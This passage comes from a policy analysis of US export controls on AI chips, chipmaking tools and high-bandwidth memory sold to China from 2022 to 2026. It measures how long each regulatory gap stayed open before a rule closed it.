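Nvidia has not published total H20 sales. The Institute for Progress estimated, based on production during 2024, that about a million were in China by April 2025. At $12,000 to $15,000 each, they would have brought in $12 billion to $15 billion. This is plausible because Nvidia's total revenue from China was around $17 billion in its fiscal year to January 2025, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA rumored with even-more-cut-down H20 AI GPU for China*. Adding the $4.6 billion from the following quarter gives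 roughly $17 billion to $20 billion for the whole period, about as much as the order the letter interrupted.

### Licences, a revenue share and the H200

The ban lasted about three months in its strict form. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20, and the government began granting them in August. Officials said they expected at least 15% of the revenue in return, but never put this in a regulation. One obstacle is the 2018 Export Control Reform Act, which bars the government from charging fees for licence applications.

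On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 and more memory. Its TPP is about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20, which the same administration had blocked in April.

BIS published the rule for such sales on 15 January 2026. Under the rule, BIS would consider licence applications for chips below two limits case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*).

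| | Limit for case-by-case review | H200 | AMD MI325X |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | Below 21,000 | about 15,800 | about 20,900 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below 6,500 | 4,800 | 6,000 |

The MI325X falls so narrowly under the TPP limit that BIS probably set the limit to allow it. In 2022 BIS had set its limits to restrict a particular chip, the A100.

An applicant has to meet a long list of conditions. The main ones are:

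- US customers must not wait longer for their orders, and the exporter must not divert manufacturing capacity from them.
- The total computing power exported may not exceed 50% of what the exporter has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test every shipment.
- The buyer must describe its physical security and how it keeps military and intelligence users from reaching the chips remotely.
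- The exporter must list the intended remote users in China, Macau and six other countries.

Case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States. The H200 is made in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to import it into the United States before sending it to China, and the government collects a 25% tariff on the import. ArentFox Schiff suggests that the tariff may be a way for the government to take its promised share without charging for a licence.

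BIS had now added memory bandwidth to its published rules, but only to sort licence applications, not to decide whether a chip needs a licence.

### What reached China

Nvidia sold very few H20s after receiving licences in August 2025, only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October. By then Beijing was discouraging purchases. After members of Congress proposed mandatory tracking features for exported chips, the Chinese government publicly questioned whether the H20 had built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied that it did. Chinese regulators also found, in a preliminary decision, that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by offering them the degraded products that US rules required.

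H200 exports also started slowly. The US government granted the first licences, for small amounts, in February 2026 and had approved ten Chinese buyers by May. Yet on 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that his description included Hong Kong.

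In August Beijing began to license imports case by case. Each company could buy up to about 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Nvidia (2026) still left China out of its data-centre forecast that month. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said shipments had stopped and none were planned, but gave no reason.

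Beijing was probably a large part of the reason. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, cites two people who said about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in early November because China had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Those deliveries are consistent with sales of $2.4 billion, but the stockpile is not, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price. Either most of the stockpile was not yet in Nvidia's sales figures, or the 600,000 figure is wrong.

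Chinese companies wanted more chips than their government let in. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier.

### Delay or permission

For most of the long gap between Raimondo's warning and the letter, the government was probably allowing the H20 by choice rather than working slowly on a restriction. Nvidia told investors that it had sold the chip "with the approval of the previous administration". BIS has not confirmed this, and "approval" may mean only that nobody objected. Still, a regulator struggling to finish a rule usually leaves some trace, such as a draft or a request for comments, and none is known for the H20 before 2025. BIS also could have added a limit on memory bandwidth to any of three rules in December 2024 and January 2025.

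| Period | What the government was doing | Delay or choice |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to September 2024 | Leaving the H20 uncontrolled while the chip looked weak for AI | Mostly choice |
| September 2024 to January 2025 | Amending chip controls without covering the H20 | Probably choice |
| January to 9 April 2025 | Discussing limits under a new administration | Delay |
| 9 April to July 2025 | Requiring a licence, with none promised | Gap closed |
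| From July 2025 | Promising and granting licences | Choice |

On this reading, the real delay lasted about eleven weeks. The second entry is the weakest, because officials may have seen the problem in the autumn of 2024 and failed to agree before the administration left office. The Institute for Progress would also dispute the first entry. In its view, AI engineers had known since roughly the spring of 2024 that inference chips would be crucial, but the government lacked the technical staff to learn this from them. If so, part of the first period reflects a failure to understand the chip rather than a decision to permit it.

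In November 2026, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Kessler had pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster.

### The open interval

The gap opened with the first H20 sales, in about April or May 2024. Mass production was due in the second quarter, and Nvidia said on 28 May 2025 that the chip had been on the market for over a year. Any small shipments before April would lengthen the interval. Noticing time is zero because the chip was publicly known months before it went on sale.

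| Part | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing time | First sales, April or May 2024 | Already public since 9 November 2023 | 0 days |
| Decision time | First sales, 1 April to 28 May 2024 | Letter to Nvidia, 9 April 2025 | 316 to 373 days |
| Effect time | Letter to Nvidia, 9 April 2025 | Same day | 0 days |

The open interval was therefore 316 to 373 days, similar to the A800's. But the government had far more warning this time, since the letter came 517 days after the first public report.

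The end date is firm only for sales without a licence. Nvidia has needed a licence to sell the H20 since 9 April 2025, so its later sales did not strictly pass through a gap. The difference matters little to a Chinese buyer, because a licensed chip computes as well as an unlicensed one. April 2025 is one answer to when China lost access to such chips, but access returned formally that August and in quantity a year later. It stopped again in November 2026 without a new American rule, and Washington, Beijing or Nvidia could each change that.

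The gap remains open to designers that haven't received a letter, who can still build a chip with modest TPP and fast memory. Nvidia has gone back to selling chips below the control thresholds. In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

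## Chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, 2022 to 2024

The rule of 7 October 2022 restricted chipmaking machines as well as AI chips, so that China couldn't make the chips itself. The tool controls applied to American companies the same day, but for most of the next year Chinese factories could still buy comparable machines from Japan and the Netherlands. In December 2024 BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside an AI chip, four months after the press reported that it was likely to. In both cases buyers had time to act before a rule they knew was coming applied to their suppliers.

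### The Dutch and Japanese rules

The most important foreign supplier is ASML, a Dutch company that dominates advanced lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon with light. China has never been able to buy its best machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light. ASML's next-best machines shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through water. They can't print the finest patterns in one pass, but a factory can make finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes 7-nanometre chips this way, including AI chips for Huawei.

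Japan's tool controls took effect on 23 July 2023. The Dutch government announced its own on 30 June, and from 1 September ASML needed a licence to export its more advanced DUV machines, according to TechNode's *China's chip-making equipment imports from the Netherlands surge tenfold in value* (2023).

Dutch deliveries continued after that date because ASML held licences to ship three of its top DUV models to China (Reuters, *ASML restricted from shipping some chip-making gear to China*, 2024). ThePrint (2024) reported that Chinese customers had been told to expect no more licences from 1 January 2024. Shortly before then, the Dutch government withdrew part of a licence for two models that cost €80 million to €90 million each. Bloomberg attributed the withdrawal to American pressure (cited in Dutch News, *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence*, 2024). The withdrawal probably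 stopped only a few machines, since ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024) mentions "a small number of customers" and no material effect on its results.

The United States didn't strictly need Dutch consent to restrict ASML's exports. Its October 2023 rule required ASML to apply for US licences to ship some older DUV machines to a limited number of advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government took over licensing for the two models concerned in September 2024, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024). Part of the allied delay therefore came from the American choice to negotiate first.

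### Why the last supplier matters

If two countries make equivalent machines and only one restricts them, the buyer switches suppliers. For any one type of tool, then:

Closing date = the latest date on which a control binds any capable supplier

A chip factory needs every one of many types of tool, so in principle denying it a single type is enough to stop it. The gap for a new factory therefore closes on the earliest of these closing dates. If American companies had been the only source of even one of these types, the October 2022 rule could have stopped new advanced factories by itself.

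American tools also kept reaching Chinese chipmakers. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that many etching, deposition and measuring tools work equally well for older and newer chips. BIS restricted these tools according to the factory's purpose. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others bought them through shell companies and partner firms. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis accused SMIC of ordering tools for 28-nanometre production and using them to make 7-nanometre chips.

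The controls still had some effect. SMIC had once expected to make hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers a month, but in late 2024 it was stuck in the low tens of thousands. (A wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips.)

### What China imported

China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose steeply around the dates of the allied rules. They totaled $5 billion in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Imports $5 Billion Worth of Chipmaking Tools*. TechNode's *China's imports of chip-making equipment rose by 93% in Q3* (2023) reported that imports from the Netherlands rose more than sixfold in the third quarter. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 24% to 46% in one quarter.

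In November China imported 16 Dutch lithography machines for $762.7 million, 1,050% more by value than a year earlier, according to Evertiq's *China's lithography imports from the Netherlands rise 1050%*. The average price was about $48 million. The two models in the withdrawn licence cost €80 million to €90 million each, so at most eight of the 16 could have been those models, and China was also buying many cheaper machines even at the height of the surge.

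Two sources give very different growth rates for China's imports of chipmaking equipment in 2023. Hsiao's *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands* puts imports of tools that make integrated circuits at $27.4 billion, up 46%. TrendForce's *China's Chip Equipment Imports Surge 14% to Nearly USD 40 Billion* (2024) relays a Bloomberg total of nearly $40 billion, up 14%, which seems to cover a broader category. If the broader total includes the narrower one, imports of circuit-making tools grew by about $8.7 billion while imports of everything else fell by nearly $4 billion. Chinese companies would then have been spending more on the kind of equipment that the new rules covered and less on the rest.

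### High-bandwidth memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies joined by vertical wires. Chipmakers place the stack beside the processor so that data reach the processor quickly. CSIS cites an estimate that HBM accounts for about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. Three companies dominate the market: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. Huawei bought most of its HBM from Samsung.

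The 2022 and 2023 rules restricted finished AI chips but largely ignored memory sold separately. A Chinese company could buy HBM and attach it to a processor of its own design. On 2 December 2024 BIS added paragraph .c to entry 3A090, with a new measure:

Memory bandwidth density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack or package in mm²

A stack that delivers 800 gigabytes per second and covers 110 mm², for example, has a density of about 7.3. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024) reports that the limit is 2 and that every HBM stack then in production exceeded it. As with performance density, dividing by area keeps small stacks from escaping the limit. CSIS gives the limit as 3.3, which is probably the ceiling for a licence exception. Officials told CSIS they meant to keep HBM2, a version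 from 2016, available to China under strict conditions.

The licence requirement covers China, the other D:5 countries, and companies headquartered in any of them, wherever those companies take delivery. It applies to Samsung and SK Hynix as well as Micron, because the Korean companies make their memory with American equipment. BIS could therefore restrict all three suppliers at once, which it had not done with toolmakers.

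In the same rule, BIS fixed its definition of advanced DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The old definition was based on the spacing of the circuit lines, but factories had been able to pack in much more memory without reducing that spacing, by using more compact cells and stacking them. The new definition is based on the size of a memory cell and the amount of memory per square millimetre.

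Exporters had to comply with most of the rule immediately and with the rest from 31 December, but buyers had warning months earlier. According to CSIS, Reuters reported in late July 2024 that HBM was a likely target, and massive stockpiling was under way by early August. CXMT, China's leading DRAM maker, had reportedly begun buying equipment to make its own HBM that February, shortly after American commentators suggested controlling it.

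### Did the coming rules cause the buying?

CSIS thinks the delay greatly weakened the controls. It argues that the United States and its allies update their rules about once a year, while Chinese companies respond much faster and make expensive bets at short notice. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, described a buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up". The South China Morning Post also attributed some orders in autumn 2023 to stockpiling before that October's American rule took effect.

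Long delivery times weaken this account for lithography. TechNode quotes Jan-Peter Kleinhans, of a Berlin think tank, who put ASML's lead time at about 18 months. Machines that arrived in late 2023 were therefore ordered in mid-2022, before the first American rule. A company that ordered a machine when the Dutch announced their controls in June 2023 could not normally have received it by December. It could only have pressed for earlier delivery of machines already on order. A slow Dutch rule can't have caused the 2022 orders, though some may still have been precautionary, since Huawei had stockpiled American chips before controls tightened in 2020.

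Imports after the deadline also suggest that much of the demand was ordinary. China imported 32 Dutch lithography systems in January and February 2024, up 256% on a year earlier but down 45% on the previous quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's chipmaking tool purchases skyrocket*. If the 45% drop compares two months with three, the monthly rate fell by only about 17%. Most of these machines were for older types of chip. Buyers may have feared that those would be restricted next, so some of this demand may not have been ordinary.

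Chinese chipmakers were expanding. CSIS reports that CXMT's capacity rose from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, mostly to make cheap conventional memory. A company growing that fast would have bought many tools whether or not it expected new rules. BIS left CXMT off the Entity List in December 2024, and an unconfirmed press report said that Japan had argued for the omission.

Imports of circuit-making tools were $8.7 billion higher in 2023 than in 2022. That increase, about a third of the 2023 total, is a rough upper limit on stockpiling. The true share was probably well below a third, because the new factories also needed tools. It could be higher only if imports would have fallen without the threat of new rules.

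The case is stronger for HBM because a buyer can store memory and use it a year later, whereas a lithography machine has to be installed and maintained. The reported stockpiling also followed the Reuters story within days or weeks, although some of it may have started earlier. CSIS gives no quantity, so it isn't clear how many AI chips the stock could supply.

On this evidence, a slow or leaked rule mostly brings purchases forward, but only when the warning is longer than the delivery time. The Dutch announcement gave buyers six months' warning, until the end of 2023, but the machines took 18 months to deliver. The delay still mattered because it let ASML deliver machines that Chinese factories had ordered long before.

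### The MATCH Act

The December 2024 rule extended American control to foreign chipmaking tools that contain even one chip made with American equipment. But BIS exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries from parts of the rule, so their governments still decided what their companies could export. Those governments still let their companies maintain machines in advanced Chinese factories, which American toolmakers are not allowed to do.

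Members of Congress proposed to end this in April 2026 with the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act. U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) sets a timetable that starts when the bill becomes law:

| Deadline | What the administration must do |
|---|---|
| 60 days | List the critical tools and the Chinese factories concerned |
| 90 days | Brief Congress on talks with allies |
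| 150 days | Certify that all allied suppliers have matching controls, or impose American ones on those that don't |
| Up to 240 days | The same, if it has used a single waiver of up to 90 days |

To use the waiver, officials would have to certify that waiting is in the national interest despite the risk of stockpiling. In June, Baumgartner (2026) proposed a slower version for the House defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, with 240 days and a waiver of up to 60 days. Recent accounts of the bill again give 150 days.

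That is less than half the time the Dutch took in 2022 and 2023. But Chinese buyers would know the deadline in advance. If the President signed the bill on 31 December 2026, they would have until at least 30 May 2027. They could gain most from stockpiling spare parts, because parts are easier to store than machines and they would need them if ASML's engineers left.

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts expect the machines to fail within a year without servicing. Its author doubts this because ASML and Tokyo Electron, the main Japanese toolmaker, mostly employ local engineers, whom Chinese factories could hire. Parts would be harder to replace, especially for lithography.

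The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Germany, France and three other countries backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said afterwards that European controls were effective and there was no leakage (Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026)). His claim doesn't really address the American complaint, which is largely about servicing that European rules allow.

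The bill looked unlikely to pass until a scandal over Nvidia chips reaching China strengthened its supporters, according to Reiners (2026) in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*. On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott endorsed adding it to the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, wrote that this was the last approval needed to add it. By then, negotiators had softened the ban on servicing to a licence requirement. Both houses still had to pass the defence bill, and Reiners expects the White House to have discretion over how strictly to enforce the resulting law.

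### The open intervals

The tool gap opened on 7 October 2022, when the American rule restricted American suppliers but not their foreign competitors. The noticing time is zero because the United States knowingly moved first and gave its allies time to follow. The gap in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) opened on 21 October 2022, when the first chip controls took effect and buying memory separately became a way to replace what they blocked. CSIS doesn't give an exact date for the first commentary on HBM, so the table uses February 2024, when CXMT reportedly reacted to that commentary.

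| Part | Japanese tools | Dutch DUV machines | HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing time | 0 days | 0 days | 468 to 496 days |
| Decision time | 228 days | 266 days | 277 to 305 days |
| Effect time | 61 days | 63 days on paper, 185 with the licences | 0 to 29 days |
| Open interval | 289 days | 329 days on paper, 451 with the licences | 773 to 802 days |

HBM's effect time is a range because the memory limit may have been among the provisions delayed to 31 December. Its noticing time is the least certain figure, since officials may have recognised the problem well before February 2024. The gap on servicing Dutch and Japanese machines in advanced Chinese factories was still open in early December 2026, more than four years after the American rule.

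## The AI diffusion rule, 2025 to 2026

Other countries can weaken the controls by reselling chips as well as by selling chipmaking machines. For years a trader in Malaysia or Singapore with no Chinese parent could buy advanced AI chips without a licence. Sending them on to China was illegal, but BIS had no chance to check the buyer before the first sale. In January 2025 BIS tried to close this gap with the AI diffusion rule, which required a licence to send the most powerful chips to any country, with exceptions for allies. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, and took eighteen months to issue a replacement.

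BIS very probably knew by October 2023 that chips could reach China through other countries. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* covers that month's rule, which extended the licence requirement well beyond China, most likely for that reason. Many countries were still not covered. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that Huawei and others could have a third company buy chips for them, and that most non-Chinese companies needed no licence. Agencies then spent eight months drafting the diffusion rule, according to Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, so they probably started around May 2024.

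### Tiers, allowances and approved operators

The rule applied to chips in paragraph .a of entry 3A090 and to computers containing them. *U.S. Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025), by the law firm Covington, describes three tiers of countries.

| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, Germany and the United Kingdom | No licence for companies based in these countries, if they certify how they will use the chips |
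| 2 | About 150 other countries | Licences normally granted until the country reaches its allowance, then refused |
| 3 | China, the other D:5 countries and Macau | Licences presumptively refused, as before |

Each Tier 2 country had an allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, enough for roughly 50,000 H100s. A country could double its allowance by agreeing on security commitments with the US government.

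Small orders didn't count toward a country's chip allowance. A company in Tier 1 or 2 could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. Thirty unrelated companies, each buying the maximum, could have brought in more chips in one year than their country's three-year allowance. CSIS saw this exemption as one of the few remaining loopholes but expected only small quantities to pass through it.

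Large buyers could avoid the country allowance by becoming approved data-centre operators, after an inspection of their ownership and security. There were two kinds of approval:

- Companies based in Tier 1 could build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3. They could keep no more than 25% of their computing power outside Tier 1, and no more than 7% in any one country there. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.
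- Companies based in Tier 1 or Tier 2 could apply for approval in a particular country, with a separate allowance for each company there. BIS set these allowances so that the largest permitted clusters would be about a year behind those used to train the most advanced models.

The rule also controlled model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with enough chips can use to run it. A buyer who obtains the weights of a finished model doesn't need the chips to train one. Under a new entry, 4E091, exporters needed a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model (one whose developer hasn't published them) trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS would refuse by default, except for companies from Tier 1. Published weights were exempt, as were closed models weaker than the best published ones, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

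### The dispute over the rule

The drafters' best argument for a worldwide licence requirement was that smugglers can move. If BIS requires licences only for countries where it has already found diversion, traders can set up in another country. A worldwide requirement closes all these routes at once. Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes* reported Sullivan as saying the rule would make it "hard" for competitors to use smuggling and remote access to evade the controls. Another official expected the required reports to show BIS where chips were going.

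Officials also said they could not wait. They estimated that American models were 6 to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones, and warned that delay would lead to stockpiling like Huawei's before earlier controls. Yet BIS gave exporters four months to comply. It explained in the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), that companies needed time to understand the requirements and comment on them.

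BIS reduced the incentive to buy early by telling exporters, in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, that it would count shipments from 1 January 2025 against each country's allowance. A rush of orders in the spring would therefore have left less for later. It is unclear how BIS would have counted shipments that didn't yet need a licence.

Chip companies objected to the rule and to how it was written. Nvidia called it "unprecedented and misguided" and said officials had drafted it in secret. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, said that the rule would cede strategic markets to competitors and that BIS had rushed it out without meaningful input from industry. Commerce Secretary Raimondo replied that BIS had "taken pains" to consult companies and lawmakers.

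Allied governments also objected, because only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in Tier 1. The rule split the EU's single market and put Poland and Portugal in the same category as countries with no American alliance. Harithas (2025), writing for CSIS, called the effect on allies and partners "collateral damage". According to the research firm Kharon, the Trump administration later said that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

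A few buyers would probably have accounted for most of the lost sales. The Biden White House said the small-order exception covered the "overwhelming majority" of orders, and most Tier 2 countries had no plans for 50,000 advanced chips. But the countries and companies that did have such plans were also Nvidia's most valuable new customers, and they could have turned to Chinese suppliers for at least some of their chips.

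The most practical objection was that BIS might struggle to administer the allowances. It needed an up-to-date count of chips in about 150 countries, and for small orders it relied largely on buyers' own declarations. CSIS expected companies to reserve part of an allowance by applying before their deals were firm, which would have made the count less accurate. It also asked how BIS would divide the last of an allowance fairly among competing applicants. An official said in January 2025 that BIS had enough resources to enforce the rule but could use more.

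### Dropped before it applied

The rule formally took effect when BIS released it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, but exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule, and Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told officials not to enforce it, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

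BIS issued three guidance documents the same day, warning companies to look for hidden Chinese ownership and to check what their customers planned to do with the chips. The guidance left the decision to sell with the exporter. BIS also said a "more streamlined" replacement rule would follow.

It then took 552 days to release one. A draft went to the White House budget office on 26 February 2026, but BIS withdrew it on 13 March (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). BIS was able to write chip rules in this period. In January 2026 it published *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which made H200 sales to China possible. The administration probably hadn't decided what should replace the diffusion rule, or gave the replacement a lower priority.

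### What non-enforcement means

A regulation stays in the Code of Federal Regulations until an agency issues another rule removing it, so announcing that it won't be enforced doesn't change the text. From May 2025, an exporter who looked up the requirement for Poland, for example, would find that advanced chips needed a licence, even though BIS said it would take no action against anyone who shipped without one.

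Senator Elizabeth Warren asked GAO in November 2025 whether Commerce could do this without informing Congress. The Congressional Review Act requires an agency to submit each new rule to both houses and to the head of GAO before it can take effect, and Congress then has 60 days to reject it by a special procedure. Commerce argued that its press release was only the first step towards a new rule, and that it had told the public how it would use its discretion over enforcement.

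GAO disagreed in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026). It accepted that agencies may choose which cases to pursue, because the law still applies to everyone. But Commerce had suspended an entire rule for every company, and had said that this would have a "significant positive impact" on the market. GAO concluded that the non-enforcement policy was a new rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. It did not review the rescission, because Commerce had announced it but not yet carried it out.

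Under GAO's reading, the diffusion rule was still law and the policy suspending it had not properly taken effect. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that this left companies to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance. The risk of not complying was probably small while the administration strongly opposed the rule, but a company building a data centre over several years had to consider that a later administration might take a different view.

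Non-enforcement caused a bigger problem for older requirements, because BIS had moved some of their text when it wrote the diffusion rule. One was the 2023 headquarters test, which covers Chinese companies' purchases abroad (Holland & Knight, 2026). After BIS said it wouldn't enforce the diffusion rule, exporters asked whether the headquarters test still applied. On 31 May 2026, more than a year after its announcement, BIS confirmed that it did, in guidance described in Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

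The 2023 list of countries had a similar problem. The worldwide requirement had replaced it in the code, so an exporter who ignored the new text could no longer find the old list there. Exporters also couldn't be sure they could rely on the new exceptions, some of which BIS had made available as soon as it published the rule.

### What the November 2026 rule changed

BIS formally removed most of the diffusion rule on 19 November 2026, when it published *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The new rule is mainly about Chinese companies renting chips in overseas data centres, but it also settled what remained of the 2025 text.

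| Part of the diffusion rule | Status from 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licence requirement for every country | Removed; BIS restored the 2023 country groups and added five countries |
| Control on model weights | Removed |
| Most of the new licence exceptions | Removed |
| Exception for developing, making and storing chips | Kept |
| US jurisdiction over foreign-made chips going to any country | Kept |

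Before 2025, the foreign direct product rule for these chips covered only certain destinations. Morrison Foerster noted that because BIS kept the worldwide version, it can require a licence for a new country without first extending its jurisdiction over chips shipped there from Taiwan. The manufacturing exception lets companies outside the arms-embargoed countries continue to assemble and test controlled products, but not train AI models on them.

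The five additional countries are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS said they present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) attributed this finding to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The rule appeared during a scandal over Megaspeed, a company that reportedly made $12 billion of deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

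Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent don't need a licence in the five countries if the exporter reports the sale. This is much easier for a large American cloud company than the diffusion rule, which would have let it put no more than 7% of its computing power in any one of them.

The administration's choice of five countries supports its earlier complaint that the diffusion rule burdened about 150 to deal with a few. It also brings back the weakness the drafters wanted to avoid, because a reseller can move from Malaysia to a country that isn't on the list. BIS has tried to make such moves less useful. The Commerce Secretary can add a country after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, and BIS has threatened import restrictions and tighter controls on countries that tolerate evasion. How well this works will depend on how soon BIS notices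 that the trade has moved.

### The open interval

The resale gap opened on 21 October 2022, when the first chip controls took effect. It closed for the five countries, at least formally, on 19 November 2026.

| Part | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing time | First chip controls, 21 October 2022 | Rule adding countries, 17 October 2023 | at most 361 days |
| Decision time before the diffusion rule | 17 October 2023 | Release, 13 January 2025 | 454 days |
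| Decision time while exporters prepared | 13 January 2025 | Non-enforcement, 13 May 2025 | 120 days |
| Decision time until the replacement | 13 May 2025 | Release, 16 November 2026 | 552 days |
| Effect time | 16 November 2026 | Binding, 19 November 2026 | 3 days |

The open interval was 1,490 days, or just over four years. If the administration had enforced the diffusion rule from 15 May 2025, the interval would have been 937 days, and the licence requirement would have covered every country. In countries on neither the 2023 list nor the new one, buyers without a Chinese parent company can still generally buy advanced chips without a licence, unless the exporter knows of a prohibited use.

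Only some of the last 552 days of decision time were delay in the ordinary sense, because the administration had rejected worldwide licensing, as it was entitled to do. But it had also promised a replacement and said it wanted to keep chips from China. By November 2026 it had decided that five countries posed an unacceptable risk. BIS could have required licences for those five in May 2025 without keeping the rest of the diffusion rule.

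## Overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies

A Chinese company can set up a subsidiary in Malaysia that buys AI chips and runs them in a data centre there. The chips then don't have to be smuggled into China, as they would if a Malaysian reseller bought them for a Chinese customer. Buying chips through a subsidiary was legal until November 2023, and from May 2025 to May 2026 exporters couldn't be sure whether it had become legal again.

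A separate gap let companies on BIS's Entity List buy through affiliates that BIS hadn't named. BIS closed it in late September 2025 and reopened it six weeks later.

The subsidiary gap matters most for advanced AI chips, which no Chinese company may freely buy. The affiliate gap matters more for weaker chips, parts and some chipmaking tools, which unlisted Chinese companies can often buy without a licence but listed ones can't.

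### The headquarters test

In October 2022 BIS began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to China or to certain companies on the Entity List. The buyer's nationality didn't otherwise matter, so a Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Singapore could buy A100s as freely as a Singaporean company, as long as the chips stayed out of China.

The headquarters test changed this on 17 November 2023 by requiring exporters to get a licence to sell such chips, anywhere in the world, to a company headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau, or with an "ultimate parent company" headquartered there. BIS would refuse these licences by default. An exporter could still sell the chips to an American company's data centre in Singapore, but was unlikely to get the licence it needed to sell them to a Chinese company's data centre there.

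According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, the test applied only if the exporter had "knowledge" at the time of the sale that the chips were going to an overseas subsidiary of a Chinese company. A buyer that hid its Chinese parent well enough could therefore get chips without the exporter breaking any rule.

Another law firm, Baker McKenzie, pointed out that it also wasn't clear whether a company could have more than one ultimate parent. For example, a Chinese company and a Malaysian company might each own half of a joint venture in Kuala Lumpur. If both count as ultimate parents, the seller needs a licence because one of them is Chinese. BIS has used the plural, "ultimate parent companies", at least once, but it hasn't settled the question.

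When BIS issued the diffusion rule in January 2025, it cited "credible open-source reporting" that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy controlled chips. BIS didn't say when the purchases were made. Purchases before November 2023 would have been legal, while any later ones would mean that sellers had missed or ignored the buyer's Chinese parent.

### How the test ended up in an unenforced rule

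The diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement made a separate test for Chinese subsidiaries abroad largely redundant. BIS therefore moved the most powerful chips (entry 3A090.a) from § 744.23, which contains the headquarters test, to the new worldwide requirement in § 742.6. It left the weaker chips (3A090.b) in § 744.23.

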